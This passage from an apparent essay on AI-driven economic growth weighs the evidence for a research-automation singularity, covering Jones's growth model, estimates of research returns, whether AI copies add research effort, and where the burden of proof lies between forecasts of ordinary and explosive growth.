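| 10 times | 3.4 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 30 times | 5.2 | 7.2 | 13.3 |

With a tenfold speed-up, more than three years of progress happen in one year even if r is only 0.5. So the weak version can hold even if most of Thorstad's objections to sustained acceleration are right. But the initial speed-up, which has no effect on whether the equation reaches infinity, now matters more than r. An advocate of the weak version is forecasting how much faster progress will be, and so needs evidence for that initial speed-up.

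For the strong version, *Rebooting the Singularity* uses a model related to Jones's. Its default assumption is that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. More generally, the number could rise with computing power to the power γ, so that the default is γ = 1. In Jones's equation with fixed hardware, the growth exponent becomes

r = 1 + γλ − β,

and a singularity requires γ × λ/β to be above 1. This γ appears in the same place as the limit on parallel research in Trammell's model.

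The evidence for λ/β comes from Erdil and colleagues' estimates for fields such as linear programming and computer vision. When the draft appeared online, a commenter found mistakes in how it reported them. The lower end of one range was 0.82, not 0.082, and the draft gave 1.51 for linear programming where the fitted model gives 1.08. The coauthor who had posted the draft acknowledged the misplaced decimal point and one other error, a fitted value of 1.58 that should have been 1.66. He had meant to use only the simpler estimates, which divide one growth rate by another, because he thought they were less prone to errors from the choice of model.

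That preference is questionable, because the simpler method had badly overstated the ratio for Stockfish. The choice also matters for linear programming. With a ratio of 1.51, a singularity requires γ above 0.66, which means that doubling computing power has to add at least 58 per cent to research effort. With a ratio of 1.08, doubling computing power has to add at least 90 per cent.

The same commenter doubted that γ is close to 1, because two copies of an AI system lack the different ideas and training that two new hires would bring. In reply, the coauthor imagined a laboratory that could copy Ava, a talented researcher. The copies would start out identical but could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that hires people soon runs out of candidates as good as Ava. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but expected a company made up entirely of Avas to have all her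 blind spots.

Both arguments are sensible, but neither gives a number. The commenter's point matters most when there are millions of copies, which is what a singularity requires and where the growth model depends most on γ. A few copies make little difference to research. Jones's λ already allows for duplicated work, but economists estimated it from people, who differ from one another more than copies do. Confidence that γ is roughly 1 is enough to show that a singularity is possible, but not enough for a forecast when the estimated ratio is 1.08.

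### Does a forecast of ordinary growth need the same defence?

Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, which is the probability that a reasonable person gives it before considering the evidence in its favour. Suppose that some evidence is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at 1 per cent should then move to about 17 per cent, and someone who starts at 20 per cent should move to about 83 per cent. Much of the dispute over the burden of proof is therefore about which prior to start from. If the prior is already low because ideas get harder to find and resources run out, using these as separate reasons to lower the probability again would count them twice.

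The best argument for treating ordinary growth differently is its record. Income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate for two centuries, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Extrapolating that rate from 1920 to 2020 would have been about right, even without a theory of why growth is steady. This forecast does well by Friedman's standard. People who forecast acceleration from a fitted curve have done much worse, as von Foerster's population curve shows. A singularity also requires many things to go right at once, and any one of several obstacles could preserve something like ordinary growth. On this view, sceptics can rely on the record, and only people who expect a departure from it need a detailed model.

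However, the growth record comes from an economy in which people did the research. If AI takes over that work, a central cause of past growth changes, and extrapolating from the record requires an argument that this change will not matter. Steady growth is also no easier to derive than explosive growth, because it needs a knife-edge assumption. Growth has sped up a great deal over the last ten thousand years, so whether a further acceleration is extraordinary depends on whether one compares it with the last two centuries or with all of history.

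The result of a statistical test can depend on which assumption bears the burden of proof. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* starts by assuming that the growth exponent is at most 1, and rejects this only if the data contradict it. Suppose researchers estimate the exponent at 0.9, with a standard error of 0.15. These data don't contradict the assumption. But they also wouldn't contradict a starting assumption that the exponent is at least 1, because 0.9 plus 1.64 standard errors is about 1.15. With data this rough, the test would keep whichever of the two assumptions it started with. It would be better to report the estimate with its range, which here includes both ordinary and explosive growth.

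How much justification a sceptic owes depends on what the sceptic claims. Someone who says only that the case for a singularity is unproven need only point out the gaps in it. Much of Thorstad's paper does this, and he concludes that nobody should place substantial confidence in the hypothesis. But he also writes that its falsity "should be uncontroversial", a much stronger claim. A government that budgets for 2 per cent growth until 2100 is also making a forecast, even if nobody there has written down an equation.

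The justification a forecast needs also depends on what it assumes about AI. If it assumes nothing, a sceptic can doubt that AI will be able to do most research this century, and past growth is then a good guide. Once the sceptic grants such AI, at a moderate price and in large numbers, past growth is a much weaker guide. A forecast of 2 per cent growth then needs a named obstacle and some evidence of its strength, just as a forecast of 30 per cent needs evidence that no obstacle is strong enough to prevent it. For software research, the obstacle might be a low γ. Trammell's proposed experiment with groups of AI agents would provide direct evidence on this, and either side could be wrong about the result.
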